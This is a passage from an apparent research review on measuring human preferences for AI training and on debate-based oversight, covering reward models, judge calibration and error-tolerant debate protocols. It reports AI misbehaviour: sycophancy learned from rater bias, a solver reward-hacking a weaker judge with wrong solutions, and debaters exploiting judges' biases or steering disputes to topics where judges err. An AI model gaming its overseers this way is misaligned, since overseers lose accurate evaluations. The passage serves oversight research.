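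Better incentives don't seem to change people's answers. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2026), in *Hypothetical Bias in the SG and TTO*, used the Bayesian truth serum to reward honest answers from 498 Dutch students and 1,298 Americans. Answers to standard gambles were the same with and without the reward.

### Questions in which the distortion cancels out

The trade-off method avoids the problem by comparing two gambles instead of a gamble and a certain outcome. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, tried it on people who imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which. The participants chose between two operations, and the table shows how long they would live after each.

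| | If it is disease 1 | If it is disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common operation | 5 years | 6 years |
| New operation | 2 years | Y years |

Each participant named the Y that would make the operations equally attractive, and the answers averaged 11.3 years. The researchers then replaced the 6 in the table with the participant's own answer and asked again. The average rose to 17.0 years, then to 23.1 and 31.5 in two more rounds.

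To see why this works, let u be the utility of a number of years, and let s and t be the weights that the participant gives to disease 2 and disease 1. Her first answer, x₁, means that

s × u(x₁) + t × u(2) = s × u(6) + t × u(5),

which rearranges to

s × [u(x₁) − u(6)] = t × [u(5) − u(2)].

Her second answer, x₂, gives

s × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = t × [u(5) − u(2)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(6). The weights cancel, and each answer is above the last by the same amount of utility. If 6 years has a utility of 0 and the fourth answer a utility of 1, the three answers between them have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The average gap between answers grew from 5.3 years to 8.4, so participants valued an additional year less when the life was already longer.

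The weights still affect the answers. Suppose two people both value every year equally. One gives the diseases equal weight and answers 9, 12 and 15 years. The other gives disease 2 only 30% of the weight and answers 13, 20 and 27 years. Each person's answers rise in even steps, so the analyst correctly infers that both value every year equally, without knowing either person's weights.

The method has several costs:

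- Comparing two gambles is harder than comparing a gamble with a sure thing. Nine of the 54 participants gave unusable answers.
- It takes one more question than a standard gamble to measure the same number of utilities.
- Each answer becomes part of the next question, so errors accumulate. If they are independent, the typical error in the ninth answer is three times that in the first.
- The weights have to stay the same from one question to the next.
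- The outcomes must be adjustable in small amounts. Years and money are, but a developer can't easily make a chatbot's answer slightly better until a rater is indifferent.

A simpler option is to make both sides of a standard gamble risky. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) asked 65 students to compare a 35% chance of living in poor health with a chance r of living in full health, with death as the other outcome in both gambles. The utility of poor health is then r / 0.35, so an answer of 28% means 0.8. They found violations of expected utility when one option was certain, but none when both were risky. Some distortion may remain, since under Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates of probability weighting, the same answer would mean a true utility of 0.89.

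### Correcting the answers afterwards

An analyst who already has standard gamble answers can try to correct them. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed a correction for probability weighting and for *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. It assumes that the person treats the sure outcome as what she already has. Full health is then a gain and death is a loss. Tversky and Kahneman found that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, so a person whose utility for the sure outcome is U is indifferent when

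w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = 2.25 × w⁻(1 − p) × U,

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses. Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + 2.25 × w⁻(1 − p)].

For an answer of 90%, w⁺ is 0.71 and w⁻ is 0.17, so the corrected utility is 0.65.

The result changes if she judges the outcomes from a different starting point. She might start from death and see everything else as a gain, or from full health and see everything else as a loss. *The construction of health state utilities* (van Osch, 2007) gives the formula for each case.

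| Answer | All outcomes seen as gains | All seen as losses | One gain and one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

An operation with an 80% chance of success is a better choice than living with back pain if her utility for living with the pain is 0.71 or 0.65, but not if it is 0.83. So the recommendation depends on a guess about how she pictured the question.

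Bleichrodt and colleagues found that their correction removed the discrepancy between the standard gamble and a second method, in which people name a sure outcome instead of a probability. Later evidence is harder to interpret, because two papers support the gain-and-loss correction for conflicting reasons. In van Osch's test on 43 people, the correction gave lower utilities than the *time trade-off*, which asks how many years in full health are as good as a longer life in poor health. Van Osch argued that the time trade-off was too high, because people are reluctant to give up years. Doctor and colleagues found that the same correction brought standard gambles into line with rating scales across 16 studies. But they also found that rating scales agreed with the time trade-off, which suggests that the time trade-off is not too high.

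Wakker and Deneffe tested the same people with both the trade-off method and standard gambles, so their results allow another check. The last column below shows the average standard gamble answers after the gain-and-loss correction.

| Outcome | Utility from trade-off method | Average standard gamble answer | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Years of life | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
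| Years of life | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Money | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Money | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Money | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The correction helps with years of life, at least for the two lower values, but makes two of the three money values much worse. Averages can hide differences between individuals, but the table suggests that a correction for one kind of outcome should be tested before it is used for another. Harrison and Swarthout (2016) note in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* that many studies assume parameter values from earlier work.

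People also differ from the median. If the person with back pain has a γ of 0.8 instead of 0.61, her answer of 90% implies a utility of 0.84, assuming probability weighting is the only bias. The cure is then worth 1.6 years, and the health service should pay for the longer life after all. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, dealt with this by measuring probability weighting and loss aversion separately for each of 99 students. Their corrections removed the difference between the standard gamble and the time trade-off for all three health conditions tested. The sessions took about 55 minutes, which may be acceptable for a health policy study but not for millions of judgments about chatbot answers.

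Correcting a person's answer is most questionable when she faces the same gamble in real life. Someone who says she needs a 90% chance of success has effectively refused an operation with an 80% chance, and using a formula to recommend that operation overrides her refusal. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend their correction only when discussing the inconsistencies with the person is impossible. That seems right, because she may decide on reflection that she underrated an 80% chance, or that she does want to avoid the risk.

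### From ratings to choices

Rating outcomes on a scale avoids the need to judge probabilities, but ratings depend heavily on what else people have in mind. Doctor and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum in which one group rated how large the number 9 is and another rated 221. The 9 got the higher rating, presumably because people compared it with other one-digit numbers. A rater who has just read five terrible chatbot answers may likewise give a mediocre one a high score.

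Developers who train AI systems on human feedback therefore often ask raters which of two answers is better. A *reward model* learns to predict these choices, and training then pushes the AI system toward answers with high predicted rewards. The usual way to turn choices into rewards is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the model assumes that

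log odds of choosing A = r(A) − r(B).

If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, the model gives A a reward 1.0 higher than B's. If they choose A 99% of the time, the difference is 4.6. Raters never state a probability, but the model treats how often they choose an answer as a measure of how much better it is.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Random mistakes make the estimated differences between rewards too small. For example, an excellent answer, a modest one and a harmful one might have true rewards of 1, 0 and −4. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model would choose the modest answer over the harmful one 98% of the time. If they also click the wrong button 10% of the time, that share falls to 89%, and the estimated difference shrinks from 4 to 2.0. The estimated difference between the excellent and modest answers shrinks only from 1 to 0.8. Adding raters would not fix this, because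 the share would settle at 89%.

The ranking is still correct, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to get the ranking right. That is enough for picking the best of several finished answers, but not when a system learns a strategy with uncertain results. If an ambitious style produces the excellent answer 75% of the time and the harmful one 25% of the time, its true average reward is −0.25, so the system should give the modest answer instead. The distorted rewards raise that average to +0.07, so training will favour the ambitious style.

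If the error rate ε is known, a developer can recover the true frequency as

(observed frequency − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) builds a similar correction into a method that trains a language model directly on choices. In the paper's experiments, the corrected method performed better than the standard one when labels contained random errors. But the correction needs a good estimate of the error rate. In the example, assuming 11% instead of the true 10% raises the estimated difference between the modest and harmful answers from 4 to 5.2, and assuming 12% gives an impossible frequency above 100%.

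Raters who err in the same direction can also reverse the ranking. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5, but B flatters the user, and flattery adds 1.0 to its appeal for every rater. They will choose B 62% of the time. Asking more raters only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. Training then produces more flattery, which turns the shared bias into a targeted error. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one.

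The Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish raters who are fooled by flattery from raters who truly value it, even if it fits the data perfectly, because both make the same choices. An experiment that changes only the tone of an answer can show how much flattery affects choices. Deciding whether the effect is a mistake requires other evidence, such as whether raters change their minds after an expert points out what is wrong with the flattering answer.

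### Asking raters how sure they are

When people choose A over B 70% of the time, it may be that everyone slightly prefers A, or that 70% of people strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model gives A the same reward in both cases. Raters could help distinguish these cases by stating their confidence, an option in the AISI research agenda described earlier.

Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) tested this idea on image classification in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*. A *soft label* spreads probability over several categories, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. Earlier researchers had built soft labels by collecting single choices from about 50 people for each image. Collins and colleagues instead asked 248 people to state probabilities. Classifiers trained on these labels performed about as well with far fewer annotators per image, but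 each judgment took considerably longer.

The benefit depends on the raters' calibration. If one rater gives A a 99% chance of being better and two others give it 40%, the average is about 60% and A wins, although most raters favoured B. If the first rater is overconfident, asking for probabilities has made the result worse than a vote. Using the median (here 40%) would limit her influence, as it would on a panel of experts, but it would also discount her judgment if she alone had noticed a serious error in B.

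Meta used a less demanding approach for its Llama 2 models in 2023. Raters said whether their chosen answer was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, and Meta trained the reward model to leave a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the stated preference was stronger. This improved the reward model's accuracy on helpfulness, especially for pairs where one answer was clearly better. Meta dropped the variable gap for Llama 3 in 2024 because it made less difference with more data. Confidence ratings may therefore be most useful when judgments are scarce, such as when only a few experts can assess an answer.

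### When the model of human choice is wrong

The Bradley-Terry model is one of many assumptions about how preferences lead to behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* relies on such assumptions to infer what a person wants from what she does. Every model of human behaviour is partly wrong, so it matters how much a small error in the model changes the inferred rewards.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that small errors in a model of human behaviour, if chosen adversarially, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also found reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, and supported this with experiments on simulated and human behaviour.

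Both can be true under the Bradley-Terry model. If raters choose an answer 62% of the time and the developer's data say 60%, the estimated difference in reward is 0.41 instead of 0.49. But if they choose it 99.99% of the time and the data show 99.9%, the estimate is 6.9 instead of 9.2, though the frequencies differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Closer to 100%, even smaller errors can change the estimate by any amount. Comparing answers of similar quality keeps the frequencies away from the extremes. A developer can then estimate a large difference by adding up several small ones, although the errors in the small ones add up too.

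Skalse and Abate (2024) were more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given limit, and concluded that very mild departures can cause very large errors. One assumption they examined is how much people discount the future. Suppose someone is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward after 100 steps. The later reward must be worth 2.7 to her if she discounts by 1% per step, but 7.5 if she discounts by 2%, and an observer can't tell from her choice alone which rate she uses.

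The worst case matters more in AI training than in a survey, because training selects behaviour that scores well under the inferred reward, including behaviour that scores well only because the reward is wrong. A developer can fit the rewards under several models of human choice and ask people again about any answers that the models rank differently. This will not reveal a mistake that all the models share, such as treating a taste for flattery as a real preference.

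## Debate with human judges who report probabilities

A flattering answer can win a rater's vote because nobody argues the other side. Debate adds an opponent who gains by pointing out the answer's flaws. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems against each other, with a person deciding which one gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the judge states a probability, the rewards can reflect how convincing each debater was as well as who won, but errors in the probability then become errors in the rewards.

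### From a credence to a reward

Under the simplest rule, each debater's score is the probability that the judge finally assigns to that debater's answer. If she is 70% sure that answer A is right, debater A scores 0.7 and debater B scores 0.3. Michael and colleagues instead used the base-2 logarithm of that probability, so A would score −0.51 and B −1.74.

The two rules encourage different behaviour when one side is far ahead. Suppose the judge is 95% sure of A, and B can raise enough doubt to lower that to 90%. Under the simple rule, B gains 0.05 and A loses 0.05. Under the logarithmic rule, B gains 1.0 and A loses only 0.08, so B has a strong reason to raise doubt and A has little reason to answer it.

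Judges lost 0.05 from their own logarithmic score for each extra round they requested. A judge therefore did best by stopping once she expected another round to raise her score by less than 0.05. Judges gained an average of 0.09 per round from debates between people, but only 0.01 from sessions with a single human adviser.

### What miscalibration does to the debaters

A judge's miscalibration can change which argument earns a debater the higher expected score. Suppose a debater can choose between a safe argument, which would bring a calibrated judge to 70%, and a risky one, which would bring her to 95% or 40% with equal probability. The risky argument might be a bold claim that the opponent could fail to refute. Under the simple rule, the safe argument is better with a calibrated judge, because it earns 70 points and the risky one earns 67.5 on average. The second row of the table shows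 a cautious judge, whose log odds are half what they should be.

| Judge | Safe argument | Risky argument | Average for the risky argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 70% | 95% or 40% | 67.5% |
| Log odds halved | 60% | 81% or 45% | 63% |

The judge's caution makes the risky argument the better choice for the debater. It lowers the safe argument's result by about 10 points. It lowers the risky argument's result by 14 points when that argument succeeds, but raises it by 5 when it fails. If the debater is on the right side of the question, switching to the risky argument makes the verdicts worse, because the safe argument always leaves the judge above 50% and the risky one does so only half the time.

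The logarithmic rule reduces this problem because it penalizes low credences heavily. With a calibrated judge, the safe argument scores −0.51 and the risky one −0.70. With the cautious judge, both score about −0.73, so the debater has almost no reason to prefer either.

A designer can also repair this kind of error. If debates with known answers show that the cautious judge's log odds are half what they should be, the designer can double them before calculating the rewards. Even without this repair, she picks the same winner as a calibrated judge after any argument, because halving the log odds never moves a credence across 50%.

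Errors that depend on the topic are harder to repair because they can change who wins. For example, the evidence might support 80% for the honest side, but the judge's log odds could be so far off on the topic that decides the debate that the other side wins.

| Subject | Error in log odds, in the honest side's favour | Credence in the honest side |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | +1.5 | 95% |
| Medicine | +0.5 | 87% |
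| History | 0 | 80% |
| Law | −0.5 | 71% |
| Statistics | −1.5 | 47% |

The judge's errors average zero across all five subjects, and the judge picks the honest side four times out of five, so a calibration test that mixed the subjects could easily miss the problem. But training rewards a debater for whatever raises the judge's credence, so over thousands of debates a dishonest debater will learn to steer every dispute to statistics, where the honest side always loses. The honest debater can try to steer toward chemistry, so the result depends on which debater has more influence over the subject. A single correction for all subjects would not help, and a separate correction for statistics would require statistics debates with known answers.

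### Market making

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed a scheme related to debate that rewards changes in a credence instead of its final level. One model, the predictor, estimates the probability that a person will assign to a claim at the end of the process. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument meant to move that estimate as far as possible in either direction. The predictor then revises its estimate, and the two models repeat these steps until the estimate settles. The developer trains the predictor to match the person's credence after reading all the arguments, then discards the adversary and uses the predictor to answer questions.

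The name comes from an analogy with a prediction market. Suppose a share costs 60 cents and pays $1 if a claim is true. A trader with a new argument that will raise the claim's probability to 80% can buy the share and expect a 33% profit. If the argument will lower the probability to 40%, the trader can buy the opposite share for 40 cents and expect a 50% profit. A stable price therefore suggests that no trader has an argument left that would move it.

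The adversary must optimize only its reward for the current step. Otherwise it could withhold arguments and release them in an order that increases its total reward. If one set of arguments moves the person's estimate from 50% to 80% and another moves it back to 50%, alternating between them moves the estimate 30 points each time, although presenting them all at once would not move it. Rewarding each step separately also lets the adversary gain by exposing a lie it told earlier, because that moves the estimate back.

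Market making works fairly well with a cautious person, whose log odds are half those of a calibrated person. Suppose the estimate for a calibrated person stands at 80%, and one argument would take her to 95% while another would take her to 60%. The adversary will present the second argument first, because it moves her further. For the cautious person, the estimate would stand at 67%, and the same arguments would take her to 81% and 55%, so the adversary will present the first argument first. If the process runs until the estimate settles, both people hear both arguments, and the designer can correct the final credence for caution. The order matters only if the process stops early or if what people hear first influences them more.

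An error in people's judgment about a particular topic survives the whole process. If people would still give a false claim 80% after hearing every argument, a well-trained predictor will report 80%, and the answer will look reliable because it is stable. A commenter on Hubinger's post noted that an answer can still be wrong after a person has stopped changing her mind about it.

An objection in the same thread concerned scale. Suppose a judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, one side claims a total for each half of the list, the other says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on the disputed half. After about ten steps, they reach a sum the judge can check. In market making, the judge has to reach the answer herself, which takes about a thousand steps. Hubinger replied that the adversary's arguments could cite the predictor's totals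 for each half. The judge would then depend on totals she can't check, which may be wrong early in training.

The post reports no experiments. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a version in which language models buy and sell claims, so the price reflects the models' collective credence rather than a person's.

### Experiments with human judges

These experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The early experiments used questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters showed the judge short quotations that the software had checked. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, and also tried GPT-4 as a debater. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models for all the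 debating. They chose 21 human judges from 30 recruits, based on how far the recruits agreed with each other and how well they explained their answers.

Few people have opinions about a story they haven't read, so later experiments used topics on which judges could start with mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people across five conditions on questions about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

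| Experiment | Debaters | Judges' accuracy after debate | Judges' accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

Debate beat consultancy in four of the five rows, but the last two experiments give a better idea of how much judges learned from the debate, because judges also answered beforehand. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy lowered it from 61% to 60%. Carro and colleagues' judges went from 41% to 58% with debate and from 51% to 49% with consultancy. With roughly 100 judges in each condition, a final accuracy of 58% is within sampling error of 50%, so debate seems to have removed false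 beliefs more than it taught judges the right answers.

### How well the judges' credences matched the facts

Michael and colleagues grouped final judgments by stated probability and averaged the gap between probability and accuracy across the groups. The average gap was 0.11 for debates between people and 0.17 for consultancies with people. With only 154 debates and 96 consultancies, even perfectly calibrated judges would show a gap of about 0.05 by chance, so the difference is at most weak evidence that judges were better calibrated in debates.

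The judges were least well calibrated when they were most confident. They were overconfident above 90% in every condition, and in debates between people, answers to which they assigned at least 95% probability were right 88% of the time. Overconfidence has a large effect on the debaters' rewards under the logarithmic rule, where the losing debater's reward falls from −4.3 to −6.6 if the judge says 99% instead of 95%. The same change hardly affects rewards under the simple rule. A developer who accepts an answer only when the judge is at least 95% sure might hope for no more than 5% errors but would get 12%.

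In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judges were underconfident after debates. If a developer discarded every judgment with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the judgments would remain, and 94% of those would be right. However, the form only accepted probabilities between 5% and 95%, so judges couldn't express the near-certainty that Michael and colleagues' judges had trouble with.

Rahman and colleagues' judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when their confidence was above 80%. Their final Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debate and much worse after consultancy. They reported confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, although guessing between two answers gives a 50% chance of being right. If some judges wrote 20 to mean "I'm guessing", treating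 that as a 20% probability distorts the score.

Carro and colleagues used a similar scale, on which 0 meant "not at all confident". In the pooled data from two of the debate conditions, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of those given a confidence of 85 or more. Confidence therefore helped show which answers to trust, but a rating of 85 should not be read as an 85% chance of being right. A simple vote among several judges was right 62.5% of the time, and weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65%, so the confidence ratings added little once there were several judges.

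Judges who know nothing about a story can rely only on the debate, while judges of COVID-19 claims also draw confidence from their existing views. This may explain part of the difference in calibration between the earlier and later experiments. The later experiments seem closer to real oversight, because people who evaluate an AI system usually already have some opinion about it.

### Confirmation bias

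An evaluator's opinion often comes from the AI itself. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they gave a probability, saw an answer from GPT-4, revised the probability, spent about 20 minutes researching online and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

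Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. New evidence should, on average, lower a calibrated person's confidence in false claims. Several participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and had taken this as support. But a beginner researching a difficult legal question may find nothing that contradicts the answer, whether it is right or wrong.

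Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but this did not help. These participants got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for the other participants and 75% for GPT-4 alone. A person who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have done as well as either group without spending 20 minutes on research.

Recchia and colleagues tested only part of a debate, in a smaller preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5. Some participants saw one AI-written argument for each answer before discussing the question with the model. They got 73% right, compared with 69% for participants who saw no such arguments and 75% for the model alone. One argument per side may be too little, since neither side can reply. But the result raises doubt about consultancy as a baseline, because an adviser who is wrong half the time is easier to beat than an ordinary AI model,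 which is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten a leading model that argues for the answer it considers correct.

### Persuading the judge

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested directly whether a debater can exploit a judge's weaknesses. They generated 68 debates about who was guilty in four detective stories. In most debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or an early emphasis meant to anchor the judge. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

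The rewriting moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average attempt to use jargon probably has a smaller effect. But training also selects for speeches that sway judges, and does so far more often. The technique helped whichever side used it, so if both debaters learn it, the effects may cancel, leaving the judge with longer and less useful speeches.

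AI systems are also becoming more persuasive than the people who debated in the early experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change British participants' views on political issues, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI moved those views 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000.

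The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Political questions usually have no correct answer, and these conversations had no opponent, so the study does not show that an AI could win a debate for a false claim. It suggests limiting the length of speeches, since a judge can't check a long list of facts in a few minutes.

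### Automated judges

People can't judge the millions of debates that training might need, so a developer would probably train an automated judge to predict human credences, much as a reward model predicts raters' choices. Learning people's average credences would remove much of the noise but keep the errors they share. If people tend to say 60% when the evidence supports 70%, or give an extra 9 points to the side that uses jargon, an accurate predictor of human judgments will do the same.

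An automated judge also makes errors. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and the human judges were each right about 70% of the time after debates, and they agreed on 68% of the verdicts. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 58%, so GPT-4o's mistakes only partly overlapped with people's. Training GPT-4o on human credences would bring its judgments closer to people's, but partly by teaching it their mistakes. Training it on correct answers would avoid that, at least for subjects where such answers exist.

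Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show how quickly a model can learn to exploit a judge's errors during training. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of those judgments in which the judge called the solution correct. As training continued, the reward rose while the solutions became less accurate, because the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

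Adding a critic that was rewarded with the remaining share of the votes largely prevented this. The judge stayed about as reliable as at the start, and the solver's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers. But in early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting the critic to 150 words fixed the problem. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They could see the failure because they had the correct answers, but in a real use of debate, rising rewards might be the only visible sign.

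The judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* were also all AI models. They assessed solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles, and a critic improved their judgments in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. The improvement came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions, and wrongful approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less for itself when there was a critic. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

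Automated judges with false beliefs may benefit less from debate than people do. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. After debates, accuracy rose from 91% to 93% for judges with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% for those with the false belief. Some other models became more accurate with either belief.

Using several automated judges instead of one may not improve accuracy much. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small language models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge. The top models mostly made the same mistakes.

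### Does debate make judges better calibrated?

In all three experiments that measured human judges' calibration, their stated probabilities were closer to the truth after debate than after consultancy. A plausible reason is that a single adviser can leave out awkward evidence, while an opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to mention it. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, 52% of the judges' mistakes involved evidence that a dishonest adviser had kept from them.

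Debate also seemed to work better with more skilled debaters. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with more capable humans, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. Khan and colleagues generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. An AI judge became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. If this trend continues, stronger models will make debate more reliable.

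But choosing the best of 16 arguments puts much less pressure on a judge than training does. Suppose one argument in 1,000 contains a trick that fools her. The chance that a set of 16 includes one is only 1.6%, whereas a model that trains on many thousands of arguments will probably encounter the trick and learn to repeat it. None of the experiments trained debaters against the people who judged them. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed the best strategies. The favourable results also came from settings with checkable quotations or cited sources, and many questions about an advanced AI system will have neither.

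Kenton and colleagues found that the same judge was reliable or useless depending on whether the critic had a word limit, which makes it hard to assume that calibration will survive training. A good calibration score describes only how a judge does against today's debaters. A developer who trains on human credences would need to keep testing the judges on questions with known answers, using debates from the latest version of the model. If the judges' credences in wrong answers rise from one version to the next, the debaters are learning to exploit the judges. Questions without known answers would still need a protocol that gives the right verdict even when the judge makes some mistakes.

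## Debate protocols built to tolerate judges' errors

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate that lets a person judge a long calculation by checking one step. Alice writes out every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. If the calculation has about a million simple steps, the judge has to read only 23 bits, 20 that identify the step and 3 that show whether Alice did it correctly. But if the judge makes a mistake on that step, the wrong side can win.

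UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate conditions for debate to work. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find, so an honest debater can lose to it even if the judge never errs. Researchers have mostly worked on the two problems separately.

### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

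In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025), Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposed a way to deal with bad human input. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but no one needs to know which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overwrite the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. Alice wins only if her argument holds whichever answers he overwrites.

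For example, Alice claims that a software update is safe. Reviewers could answer 20 questions about it, all equally likely to come up. Because ε is 5%, Bob may overwrite one answer. The table shows what happens when the update is safe and every correct answer would support Alice.

| Alice's argument | Reviewers make no mistakes | Reviewers get one of her answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on one answer | Loses | Loses |
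| Needs two of three answers | Wins, 2 to 1 | Loses, 1 to 2 |
| Needs three of five answers | Wins, 4 to 1 | Wins, 3 to 2 |

In the last column, Bob overwrites a second answer, so a true claim may need enough support to survive both the reviewers' mistakes and his changes.

The rule blocks false claims because Bob can use it to correct the reviewers. If the update is unsafe but a mistaken answer gives Alice a two-to-one majority, Bob overwrites that answer and wins. As long as people are wrong on no more than a fraction ε of questions, he can correct every mistake, and Alice can't win with an argument that the right answers would defeat. But Bob has to know which answers are wrong, and Irving's result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving thought a similar result might hold for limited debaters, but was not confident.

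Bob also has to commit to his choices before the debate, or he could exceed his limit. A list covering every possible question would be far too long, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question separately. The developer can draw random questions and count how many Cliff would reject. If the limit is 1% and Cliff would reject 2%, a sample of 2,000 questions will contain about 40 rejections instead of 20. No person has to answer these questions, so the check is easy to run. Cliff's task is harder, because he has to work out which answers to reject before seeing how the debate develops.

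### Which questions the error rate covers

The limit on errors depends on which questions a designer counts. Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally receive from the possibly very different ones that trained debaters end up asking. For example, people could be wrong on 1% of normal questions, while almost all the questions in debates could come from a strange 1% on which people are often wrong.

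If the designer measures Bob's limit against normal questions, Bob can overwrite every answer in the debate, and Alice loses even when she is right. If the designer measures it against the debaters' questions, Bob can overwrite only 1% of the answers, but people may get half of them wrong. A developer can observe what trained debaters ask, but still has to assume that people answer those questions well. That assumption is hard to justify if training has rewarded Alice for finding questions that people get wrong.

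The commenter Wei Dai showed that the rule could block true claims even with a perfect judge. Dai imagined a judge who always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. Alice makes a true claim about one program but can't prove it herself. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob can overwrite every answer she needs. He can do this in Irving's procedure because his copy is frozen after he sees the question under debate.

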